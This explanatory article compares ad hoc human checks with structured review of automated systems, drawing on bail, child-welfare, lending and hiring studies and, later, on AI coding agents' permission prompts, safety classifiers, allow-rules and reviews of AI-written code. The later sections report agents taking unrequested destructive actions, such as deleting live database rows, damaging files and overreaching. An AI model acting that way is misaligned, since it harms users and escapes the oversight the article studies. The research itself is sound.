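# Ad hoc human checks and structured human review of automated systems

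## What separates an ad hoc human check from a structured review?

Human oversight of automated systems means keeping a person in a position to notice when software has decided or acted wrongly, and to intervene. Banks use it when software scores loan applications, and hospitals use it when software reads scans. Software firms use it when they have code edited by an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Oversight policies often don't specify how the person gets involved, and very different arrangements are all called human oversight.

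Human checks range from ad hoc to structured. In an ad hoc check, someone steps in at their own discretion because something looks wrong. For example, a loan officer reads a refusal letter, finds it odd and calls up the file. She was not required to look or told what to look for, and if she concludes that the refusal was right, there is no record that she checked. An organisation builds a structured review into its process. A defined event triggers the review, and a designated reviewer applies set criteria, has the authority to change the result and leaves a record. An override occurs when either kind of check leads a person to depart from the system's output.

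*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as something deliberate that "does not arise incidentally". An organisation has to assign people to the role and train them for it, so the loan officer's intervention would not count. This definition is sensible for someone designing a hospital's procedures, but it is less useful for comparing what the two kinds of check achieve, because an arrangement can have some features of structure and lack others.

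### The features of structure

The trigger determines which cases a person sees. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises companies to require approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting data or making a payment. It also advises requiring approval when an agent behaves oddly, for example by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. A company can list the deletions and payments in advance, but it needs a way to detect the odd route while the agent is running. The design in *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) covers both kinds of trigger. Its specification fixes some checkpoints, and an orchestrator, the program that coordinates a group of agents, can call for a manual review when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs. A less structured trigger is a standing instruction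 to staff to look at anything strange. Without that instruction, a check depends on whether someone, such as a loan officer, is curious enough to look.

An ad hoc check is done by whoever happens to notice a problem, while a structured review assigns the job to someone, so the organisation can ask beforehand whether that person could spot a mistake. IMDA gives the example of a user who has an agent write code and may lack the engineering knowledge to judge how robust it is. Assigning more people does not always help. Gaube and colleagues applied their own template for documenting oversight to a hiring system and found two formally designated overseers, with a risk that responsibility would be diffused between them. The same risk could arise in any four-eyes check, which requires two people to examine the same decision.

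In a structured review, someone else usually chooses what the reviewer sees. IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, rather than long logs that few people could decipher. An informal checker gets no such prepared material, which can sometimes help her. A loan officer, for example, can phone the applicant and ask, which a review screen may not allow.

Criteria and authority are easy to neglect once the reviewer's role exists on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Client advisers could override the category. But they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper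 from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions. The advisers were designated reviewers with formal authority, but they had no criteria and a manager could withdraw that authority. Overrides therefore depended on each adviser's courage, which made the arrangement closer to an ad hoc check than it looked on paper. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure throughput.

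A record is the feature that ad hoc checks most often lack. A decision log records what the system proposed, what the reviewer saw and did, and why. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that the reviewer write a justification before approving or rejecting. The log should include approvals as well as overrides, because a list of overrides does not show how many cases the reviewer examined and approved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls for "a record of actions, not of predictions" if people are to review an agent's work.

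Someone also has to check the reviewers, because two well-known tendencies can lead them to rubber-stamp outputs, approving them without examination. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. Habituation is the decline in attention to a prompt or task after many uneventful repetitions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve an agent's requests for permission to act, one after another, until they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

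IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the system and how quickly they respond, since very few overrides or very short response times may indicate a problem. An excellent system would also produce few overrides, so the override rate means little alone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore compares it with the machine's measured error rate, since an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. It also proposes placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real cases to measure whether reviewers notice them. Seeded errors matter because the override and error rates can match by chance. A reviewer who overrides 2% of the decisions of a system that is wrong 2% of the time may be overriding the wrong ones.

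### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and regulators usually describe a person's position as in, on or out of the loop. The loop was originally a control circuit between a machine's sensors and its motors. *Humanwashing* (2026) points to a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues, perhaps one of the earliest of its kind, in which the circuit also includes a human operator. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission gives typical modern definitions in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*. With a human in the loop, no decision goes ahead unless a person actively approves it. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person supervises and can take over when something unexpected happens. With the human out of the loop, nobody can override the system.

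"Over the loop" has no settled meaning. PDPC treats it as another name for "on the loop", giving the example of a driver who adjusts the satellite navigation halfway through a journey. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, report a newer sense, in which the person over the loop has power over the system's goals and constraints. So the phrase can mean either watching a system run or writing its rules beforehand. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, complain that such inconsistent terms make it unclear what kind of oversight people mean.

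Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose setting aside the spatial picture and asking what would happen if the person did nothing. If there would be no decision, the person's role is constitutive, which they compare to a gate. If there would still be a decision but the person could stop or change it, the role is corrective, which they compare to a switch. Laux drew the same distinction in earlier work, calling the two roles first-degree and second-degree oversight. The role can differ even between set-ups that look almost alike. It is constitutive if the system acts once a person approves, but corrective if the system acts after a short delay unless a person vetoes.

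For Baum and Laux, an overseer is someone prepared to monitor a process and able to intervene to substantially reduce its risks. A person who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is part of the process rather than its overseer. One person can hold both roles, though Baum and Laux warn that running a process makes it harder to keep a critical distance from it.

The distinction between gates and switches only partly matches the one between structured and ad hoc checks. An ad hoc check is always a switch, because nothing waits for it, but a structured review can be either. A gate has a built-in trigger, because every case stops there, but it may lack the other features of a structured review, such as criteria, useful evidence, and a check on the person who clicks. Gates take time, and practitioners seem to use them selectively. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding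 Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of coding-agent workflows and found human approval in 36% of them, concentrated where the agent's actions were destructive or financial, or reached live or outside systems.

A person can also intervene before, during or after a decision. Before a lender's system decides anything, someone can set the cut-off score and specify which applications the system must escalate, meaning pass to a human. During the decision, a reviewer can look at a refusal before it takes effect. Afterwards, an applicant can appeal, or an auditor can read last month's refusals. Baum and Laux distinguish "during" from "after" by whether the person can still change the decision before it takes effect, so a batch of refusals that waits overnight for a reviewer's release still counts as "during". EDPS considers intervention during the decision the most consequential, because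 the operator can still prevent the harm.

Baum and colleagues think that AI agents make the earlier stage more important. Their example is an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve each action, she would gain nothing from having the agent, but if she only reviewed overall patterns later, she would miss what mattered to her in particular messages. They propose that she set out rules and values in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask, and revise them after inspecting what it did. The stopping conditions are triggers, so her advance work provides part of the structure for any review while the agent runs, but only for situations she anticipated.

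### A lender's wrong refusals

The catch rate is the share of a system's errors that the human check finds and corrects. It is the product of three factors:

catch rate = share of errors that reach a person × share of those that the person recognises × share of those that end in a correction

In this example with invented figures, a lender's system decides 1,000 applications a day and wrongly refuses 20 applicants. A structured review pulls a random 10% of the files, so reviewers see an average of 2 of the 20 errors. They recognise 60% of the errors they see, and 90% of those recognised errors lead to a corrected decision. The other 10% stay uncorrected because of a deadline or because a manager disagrees. The catch rate is 10% × 60% × 90% = 5.4%, or about one wrongly refused applicant a day.

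Better reviewers would not change this much, because nine in ten errors never reach them. Even if they corrected every error they saw, they would catch only 10% of all errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about public services, where oversight depends partly on which outputs are routed to reviewers, so appointing competent people is not enough. Its experiment was small, covering one model and one task, and did not observe reviewers at work.

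Suppose a loan officer has noticed the system misreading the accounts of self-employed applicants. Without being asked, she pulls 25 of these applicants' refusals each day, and they include 8 of the 20 errors.

| Check | Reach a person | Recognised | Corrected | Catch rate | Errors put right per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, 100 files | 10% | 60% | 90% | 5.4% | 1.1 |
| Same sample, sharper reviewers | 10% | 90% | 90% | 8.1% | 1.6 |
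| Officer's hunch, 25 files | 40% | 60% | 90% | 21.6% | 4.3 |
| Officer's hunch, with a manager who blocks half her corrections | 40% | 60% | 50% | 12.0% | 2.4 |

With a quarter of the files, she catches four times as many errors as the random sample does, and she still catches many more even with an obstructive manager. All of her advantage comes from the first factor, because she knows where to look and a random sample is deliberately drawn without that knowledge.

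The lender, however, would see almost none of this. Its accounts might show that about four refusals a day became loans, but nobody could say what share of the errors that was, because nobody has counted them. Nor would anyone know how many mistakes the officer had in front of her and missed, since she keeps no note of the files she leaves alone. The share corrected is the one factor she might estimate herself, if she remembers the times her manager said no.

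The lender can use the random sample to estimate how many refusals are wrong. The sample's 100 files contain 2 errors on average, of which reviewers recognise 1.2, so a naive estimate would be 12 wrong refusals per 1,000. If seeded errors show that reviewers recognise only 60% of mistakes, the lender can divide 1.2 by 0.6 to get the true figure of 2 per 100, or 20 per 1,000. It would need some weeks of files, because daily counts this small vary a lot, and the seeded errors would have to be as hard to spot as the real ones. An organisation could also combine the two kinds of check, letting the officer follow her hunch and sampling at random to find out what she misses.

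A catch rate measures only the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch. A reviewer who reversed every loan refusal would catch every wrongful refusal, but would also lend to people who cannot repay. Any comparison of the accuracy of ad hoc checks and structured reviews therefore has to count the correct decisions that reviewers overturn as well as the wrong ones they catch.

The two can differ in durability, speed and accountability, as well as in accuracy on a given day. The officer's 21.6% drops to zero in the week she goes on holiday, and a tired reviewer's 60% may not last either. At ten minutes a file, the random sample takes almost 17 hours of staff time a day and the officer's selection a little over four. Applicants also wait longer when a refusal is held for review. Accountability depends on whether anyone can later establish who decided and on what grounds. An applicant whose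 refusal the officer overturned may find no reason on file. Under random sampling, 900 of each day's 1,000 applicants have no human decision to ask about.

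## How accurate are people when they intervene case by case?

The lending example assumed that the loan officer recognised 60% of the errors she saw, and it left out any correct refusals she overturned. People vary enormously in how many errors they recognise and how many correct decisions they overturn. Some of the best evidence comes from an American bail court, where overriding a risk score made most judges' decisions worse and a small minority's better.

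After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail until the trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm recommends release or detention and the judge can override it for any reason. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

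Angelova and colleagues' 2023 working paper has the same headline results and covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm adds up points for things like age, prior arrests and pending charges. The judge sees two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A 6 for new arrests leads to a recommendation to detain. Judges departed from 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video link and usually lasted less than five minutes.

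These overrides are only partly ad hoc, because a judge sees every case, whether or not anyone finds it odd, but decides for herself when to depart from the recommendation. The study is therefore mainly evidence about one factor in the catch rate, which is whether a person can tell a wrong output from a right one.

### Scoring the overrides

A lenient judge can expect more missed court dates among the people she releases than a strict colleague, even if she is just as good at judging risk. To avoid penalising leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores:

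effect of a judge's discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released

Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. A positive result means the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate. The law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge cannot defend a poor result by saying she was pursuing another legitimate aim.

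Judges had detained some people the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges more or less at random within a shift. Among defendants who score below a given cut-off, each judge therefore faces a similar mix of people, but lenient judges release nearly all of them and strict judges release fewer. One can plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, draw a line through the points, and read off its value at 100% release. That value estimates the misconduct rate if the whole group had been released. Repeating this at different cut-offs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

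The line reached an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants together. The judges had released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct. If the judges had held back the riskier defendants, the rate among those released should have been lower than the estimate for everyone, but it was slightly higher. The gap is only a little larger than the estimate's standard error of one percentage point, so it is weak evidence by itself. Releasing everyone would still increase the number of incidents, from 13.2 to about 14.7 per 100 defendants, because more people would be free to commit them.

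The evidence comparing judges with the algorithm is firmer. Compared with the algorithm at the same release rates, judges raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of them did worse than a lottery, though that figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Against a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

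Other tools have not beaten judges so clearly, so how good a person's overrides look depends partly on the tool being overridden. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts and finds mixed results. In one of the studies it covers, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, a well-known tool called the Public Safety Assessment made more errors by itself than judges did. A randomised trial of the same tool found that showing it to judges did not significantly change their error rates.

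### What the better judges did differently

The 10% figure estimates how common good overriders are, after allowing for luck, but it doesn't identify them. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, individual results were generally too noisy to measure each judge's performance reliably. Skill did seem to persist, since results in the first half of a judge's cases predicted results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise.

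To find out what skilled judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues had to define "high-skill" loosely. They included every judge whose estimated probability of underperforming the algorithm was below 90%, so the group probably contains some who did underperform it. As a group, these judges lowered misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, while the other judges raised it by 3.5 points.

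Years of experience, political affiliation, gender, race and a law degree did not predict whether a judge was in the high-skill group, and neither did how often she overrode the algorithm. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group. Both groups treated the algorithm's inputs almost identically. They seem to have differed in how they used facts available to the judge but not to the algorithm, which economists call private information. These included the defendant's address, the details of the charge and notes from the pretrial officer.

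Weaker judges were less willing to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people whose report listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though these factors did predict misconduct and pretrial officers list them to support a possible override. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones reported paying less attention to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

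High-skill and weaker judges also imposed different conditions on the people they released. Weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set cash bail, while high-skill judges were about 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If treatment or supervision itself reduces misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' advantage came from choosing better conditions rather than from predicting better, and comparing misconduct rates cannot separate the two effects.

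Recent events also affected judges' decisions. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on release, her release rate for unrelated defendants fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over her next four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth. The drop was concentrated among the weaker judges. It was 10 points for non-white defendants and a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white ones. Misconduct among those released hardly changed, which suggests that the judges had become harsher without getting better at identifying risky defendants.

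### When the score itself is faulty

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to "screen in", meaning investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". A worker can still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

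The county later discovered that live database queries had been returning zeros in place of real values, so some families had received the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 referrals to recalculate what the tool should have shown and compare it with what staff had seen and done. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

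Staff screened in 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger where the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations largely supported these decisions, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the under-scored families they visited in this range, compared with 15% of the rest. Staff still took the tool into account. After it was introduced, their decisions followed the risk scores more closely, and the share of investigations that ended without services fell from 63% to 56%.

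These workers did much better than the typical bail judge, but they still investigated more than half of the calls wrongly labelled mandatory, a catch rate of 43% at best. This measure is rough, because some of those families may have deserved a visit even at the correct, lower score. Below the top of the scale, staff showed no clear tendency to discount inflated scores. They were better at recognising when a score was too low than when it was too high.

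The workers may not have realised that the software was faulty. A worker who forms her own view of a call and lets the score shift it a little will produce the same pattern without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which suggests that nobody did. A worker could make a good decision about one family without telling anyone that the next family's score might also be wrong.

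For the mandatory calls, a supervisor had approved each override, so the figures don't show how much of the good judgment was the worker's own. But staff did best on calls with middling scores, which they could investigate without anyone's permission.

### Information, anomalies and feedback

The bail and child-welfare results are compatible, partly because the researchers judged decisions against different standards. Angelova and colleagues compared bail decisions with what defendants went on to do. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly compared hotline staff's decisions with the score the tool would have produced from correct data. To do well by that standard, staff only had to depart from the tool's score when its inputs were false, not predict better than a working algorithm.

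*Beyond AI advice* (2026) distinguishes between relying too little on a machine's advice and being unable to tell correct advice from incorrect. The difference between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice measures this second problem. If the two rates are equal, people's overrides are no better than chance, however many they make. In Allegheny the rates differed, which means staff had information besides the score.

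They had heard the call, could read the family's real history in the county's records where the tool had counted zero, and had learned to do the job before the tool existed. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which people had none of these advantages. The researchers recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and had to choose which of the two to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals who were hiring were paid according to how many sums the chosen applicant had got right, and those who were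 lending were paid according to how much the applicant had repaid.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received them from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

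The warning made no visible difference, because participants were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. They followed neither closely, choosing an applicant only about 55% of the time even when that applicant's overall grade was two points higher. Still, the systems influenced participants enough to change who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

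The experiment supports that conclusion for people in the participants' position, but that position was weak. Although they had been warned about the system, they had no evidence of their own with which to correct it. They saw six facts about each applicant, all of which the generic system used, and they couldn't interview anyone or ask for a reference. They were paid for picking high performers, not for being fair, and most would have earned more by always following the system they were given, even the discriminatory one.

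Private information helps only if people know which parts of it matter, and to learn that they need to find out how their decisions turn out. Bail judges rarely find out. When a released defendant is arrested again, the new case generally goes to a different judge, and nobody can tell a judge whether someone she detained would have behaved well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that ordinary people predicted reoffending relatively well in an experiment that told them immediately whether each answer was right. People did considerably worse in experiments without that feedback. In follow-up interviews, some of Gaudeul and colleagues' participants complained that they had no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and asked for more guidance on when to override.

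Planners who forecast demand for products eventually see the sales figures, yet many of their adjustments still make forecasts less accurate. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where planners could adjust a statistical forecast by hand. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic. A planner who makes a large change probably has a definite reason, such as a promotion missing from the software's data, whereas a small change may be little more than tinkering. Forecasting software has improved since 2009, but the distinction between large and small adjustments is still useful.

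Staff in Allegheny also seem to have coped with large errors in the score. When the tool should have labelled a call mandatory but displayed a much lower score, staff investigated about as often as when it displayed the right one. This held even when the score was more than 12 points too low. A very low score for a family with a long history of referrals looks odd to anyone who reads the file. There is no such clue when a bail score is calculated correctly, because a defendant who will miss court may look much like one who won't.

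### Should people commit in advance to defer?

In the talk *Humans Out of the Loop*, Syracuse University philosopher Himmelreich (2026) argues that in some situations people should give up the option to override automated systems. His argument starts from a claim about metacognition, people's ability to judge the quality of their own thinking. He holds that people who use decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow the machine's advice less in the cases where it would help them most. For example, a loan officer might overturn a refusal that looks obviously wrong because she has missed what makes the application complicated.

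Trying harder in the moment would not help her, because the case doesn't feel hard. Himmelreich argues that decision-makers who know they have this weakness should commit in advance to defer to the AI, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. If they don't, he argues, third parties may make the commitment for them. An employer, for instance, could take away their power to override the AI.

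An experiment by Sele and Chugunova, described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), points in a similar direction. Participants could get estimates from a statistical model or from other people. According to the post's full title, a human in the loop increased uptake but decreased accuracy. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, also cite the experiment's finding that people monitoring the recommendations were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones. These monitors accepted bad advice, while the decision-makers Himmelreich describes reject good advice, but both groups intervene in the wrong cases.

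The bail study supports his conclusion for most judges, but not necessarily his explanation. If weak judges went wrong by misjudging which cases were hard, one might expect them to override at different points on the risk scale from strong judges, but both groups overrode at similar rates all along it. The weak judges seem instead to have reacted to uninformative details. A blanket commitment would also lose the contribution of the judges who beat the algorithm. Exempting only those judges would fit the evidence better, but a court would struggle to identify them because 600 cases per judge are too few, and a smaller organisation would have even less data.

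Allegheny is a harder test for the proposal. If hotline staff had promised to follow the score, they would have investigated every call wrongly labelled mandatory, instead of 57% of them. Worse, they would have treated some high-risk families as moderate or low risk because a query had returned zeros. Himmelreich limits his claim to some situations and could reasonably exclude broken machines. But the county did not know at the time that the tool was broken, so the staff could not have known that their promise no longer applied.

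A commitment with an exception might work better, such as deferring to the score unless the file contradicts one of the facts used to calculate it. That would stop a judge from detaining someone over an out-of-state address, and it would let a hotline worker correct a false zero. The worker would need to see the tool's inputs, though, and in Allegheny the tool displayed only the score. Someone would also have to think of the exception beforehand.

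### What a procedure cannot list in advance

College advisers often learn things about students that aren't in any database. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines a programme at Georgia State University in which software flagged students at risk and specially trained advisers decided what to do about them. In a randomised trial with 1,037 students, the programme raised the six-year graduation rate by 7%. The five advisers logged 5,269 meetings and chose from 20 interventions, such as correcting a schedule or referring the student to career counselling.

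Schechtman and colleagues tested whether an adviser's choice of intervention was still related to how the student later did, after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. If it was, the adviser may have been acting on information the algorithm would not have had. Five kinds of intervention showed this relationship, and the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of all the interventions were plausibly targeted in this way. The advisers' notes mention money problems, career goals and personal circumstances. The researchers point out that the relationship does not prove that an intervention helped. Georgia State was also the only one of the trial's eleven institutions to show significant benefits, so the result may not transfer easily.

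Discretion can also protect people from arbitrary choices in software design. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, admissions officers at a selective American university saw a score beside each of 19,545 applications, supplied by one of two similarly accurate models chosen at random. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet an applicant's chance of admission hardly depended on which model's score the officer saw. The essays and references may have outweighed the score, or the officers may have paid little attention to it. The experiment cannot show whether the officers chose well, because there is no agreed right answer in admissions.

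Letting people override an algorithm can reduce racial disparities, but it also allows them to act on prejudice. Lee and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues on the Allegheny hotline, where the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were screened in. Workers' judgement reduced the gap to 9%. They also cite Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override the recommended default and impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants.

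An organisation can write down some of what its best people know. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to concentrate on the relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, or adding those facts to the algorithm. A university could likewise require advisers to ask every student about money, so that asking no longer depends on an adviser's instinct. But a student may then mention a sick parent or a falling-out with a professor, and the adviser has to decide whether it matters. People writing rules for the Allegheny hotline in 2016 would probably not have planned for a query that returned zeros. Staff could still make good decisions about many of the affected families, because they had listened to the caller and could look up the family's history themselves.

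## Do informal checks weaken with repetition?

A hotline worker in Allegheny County could spot a wrong score because she had other information about the family. After a thousand correct scores, she might stop looking for that information. This is hard to measure when checks are purely ad hoc, because nobody records the times when someone could have looked and didn't.

The best data come from two checks that software developers carry out many times a day. One is the permission prompt, in which an AI agent asks the user to approve a single action before it runs. The other is the review of a pull request, which is a proposed change to code. Both checks are partly structured. A prompt has a fixed trigger, and the user has full authority to refuse, but she usually has no criteria and decides for herself how closely to look. Code review often has an assigned reviewer, and in open-source projects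 it leaves a public record.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced a new default setting for the company's coding agent, describes an experiment on permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

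The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. An automated classifier, a model that evaluates each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding them to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, with 110 commands still getting past both.

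Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Some testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking through prompts. Others may not have cared much, since the files weren't theirs.

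Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly and would have approved the command at the fifth prompt too. Anthropic did not report how many testers were in each group. If only 60 saw the command late, the 5% would be three people. It also did not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands, which a catch rate does not measure.

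Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result favoured it. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is still probably too wide for these weaknesses to explain, but the fall from 17% to 5% is less certain.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Unlike the testers, these users had their own work at stake. But they were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and people who approve actions by hand may do different work from people who don't.

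### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many of them are clicking reflexively. Like an override rate, this figure can't show by itself whether they are. If 3% of requests are unsafe, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, but so does someone who refuses 3% at random and misses nearly all the unsafe ones. A test with a planted command, like Anthropic's, can distinguish these two reviewers.

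Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of requests for single actions. This suggests that people push back when they have something substantial to read, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer may reject a safe plan because it builds the wrong feature, and she has less reason to reject a request to list the files in a folder.

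Self-reports are an imperfect measure of how carefully people read. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission prompts. Almost half (47.7%) believed they read the prompts carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

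About 77% of the same practitioners said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If they really do this, skimming the rest may do little harm. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which is a reason for doubt.

### Users who turn the prompts off

A user who is tired of prompts in Claude Code can also write an allow-rule, which lets a type of command run without her approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

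Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is hardly narrower because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share of active users who have allowed almost anything to run could be between a quarter and a half. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

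As people get used to prompts, they recognise a smaller share of the errors they are shown. Allow-rules weaken the check further, because the user never sees errors in the actions a rule covers. Even a user who reads every remaining prompt carefully could therefore miss most errors.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it did no damage. They do suggest that people give up on prompts because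 a user who can't tell from a prompt what the command will do loses little by not seeing it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares rules that people write in advance with approval of each action and with automated review. In the experiment, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Salerno and colleagues report that the participants' rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than either alternative. Most of the rules participants chose required the agent to ask them, and they later approved most of the overreaching actions themselves.

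### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

Anthropic's experiment compared different people at different points in a session, whereas *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time. It used records from January to July 2025 of open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The study covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. A reviewer can approve a pull request, request changes or only comment.

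Yu and colleagues put the reviews in order of each reviewer's experience with AI-written code, divided them into tenths and pooled the results:

| Experience, earliest tenth to latest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (%) | 27.9 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 28.1 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Changes requested (%) | 11.2 | 11.3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.6 |

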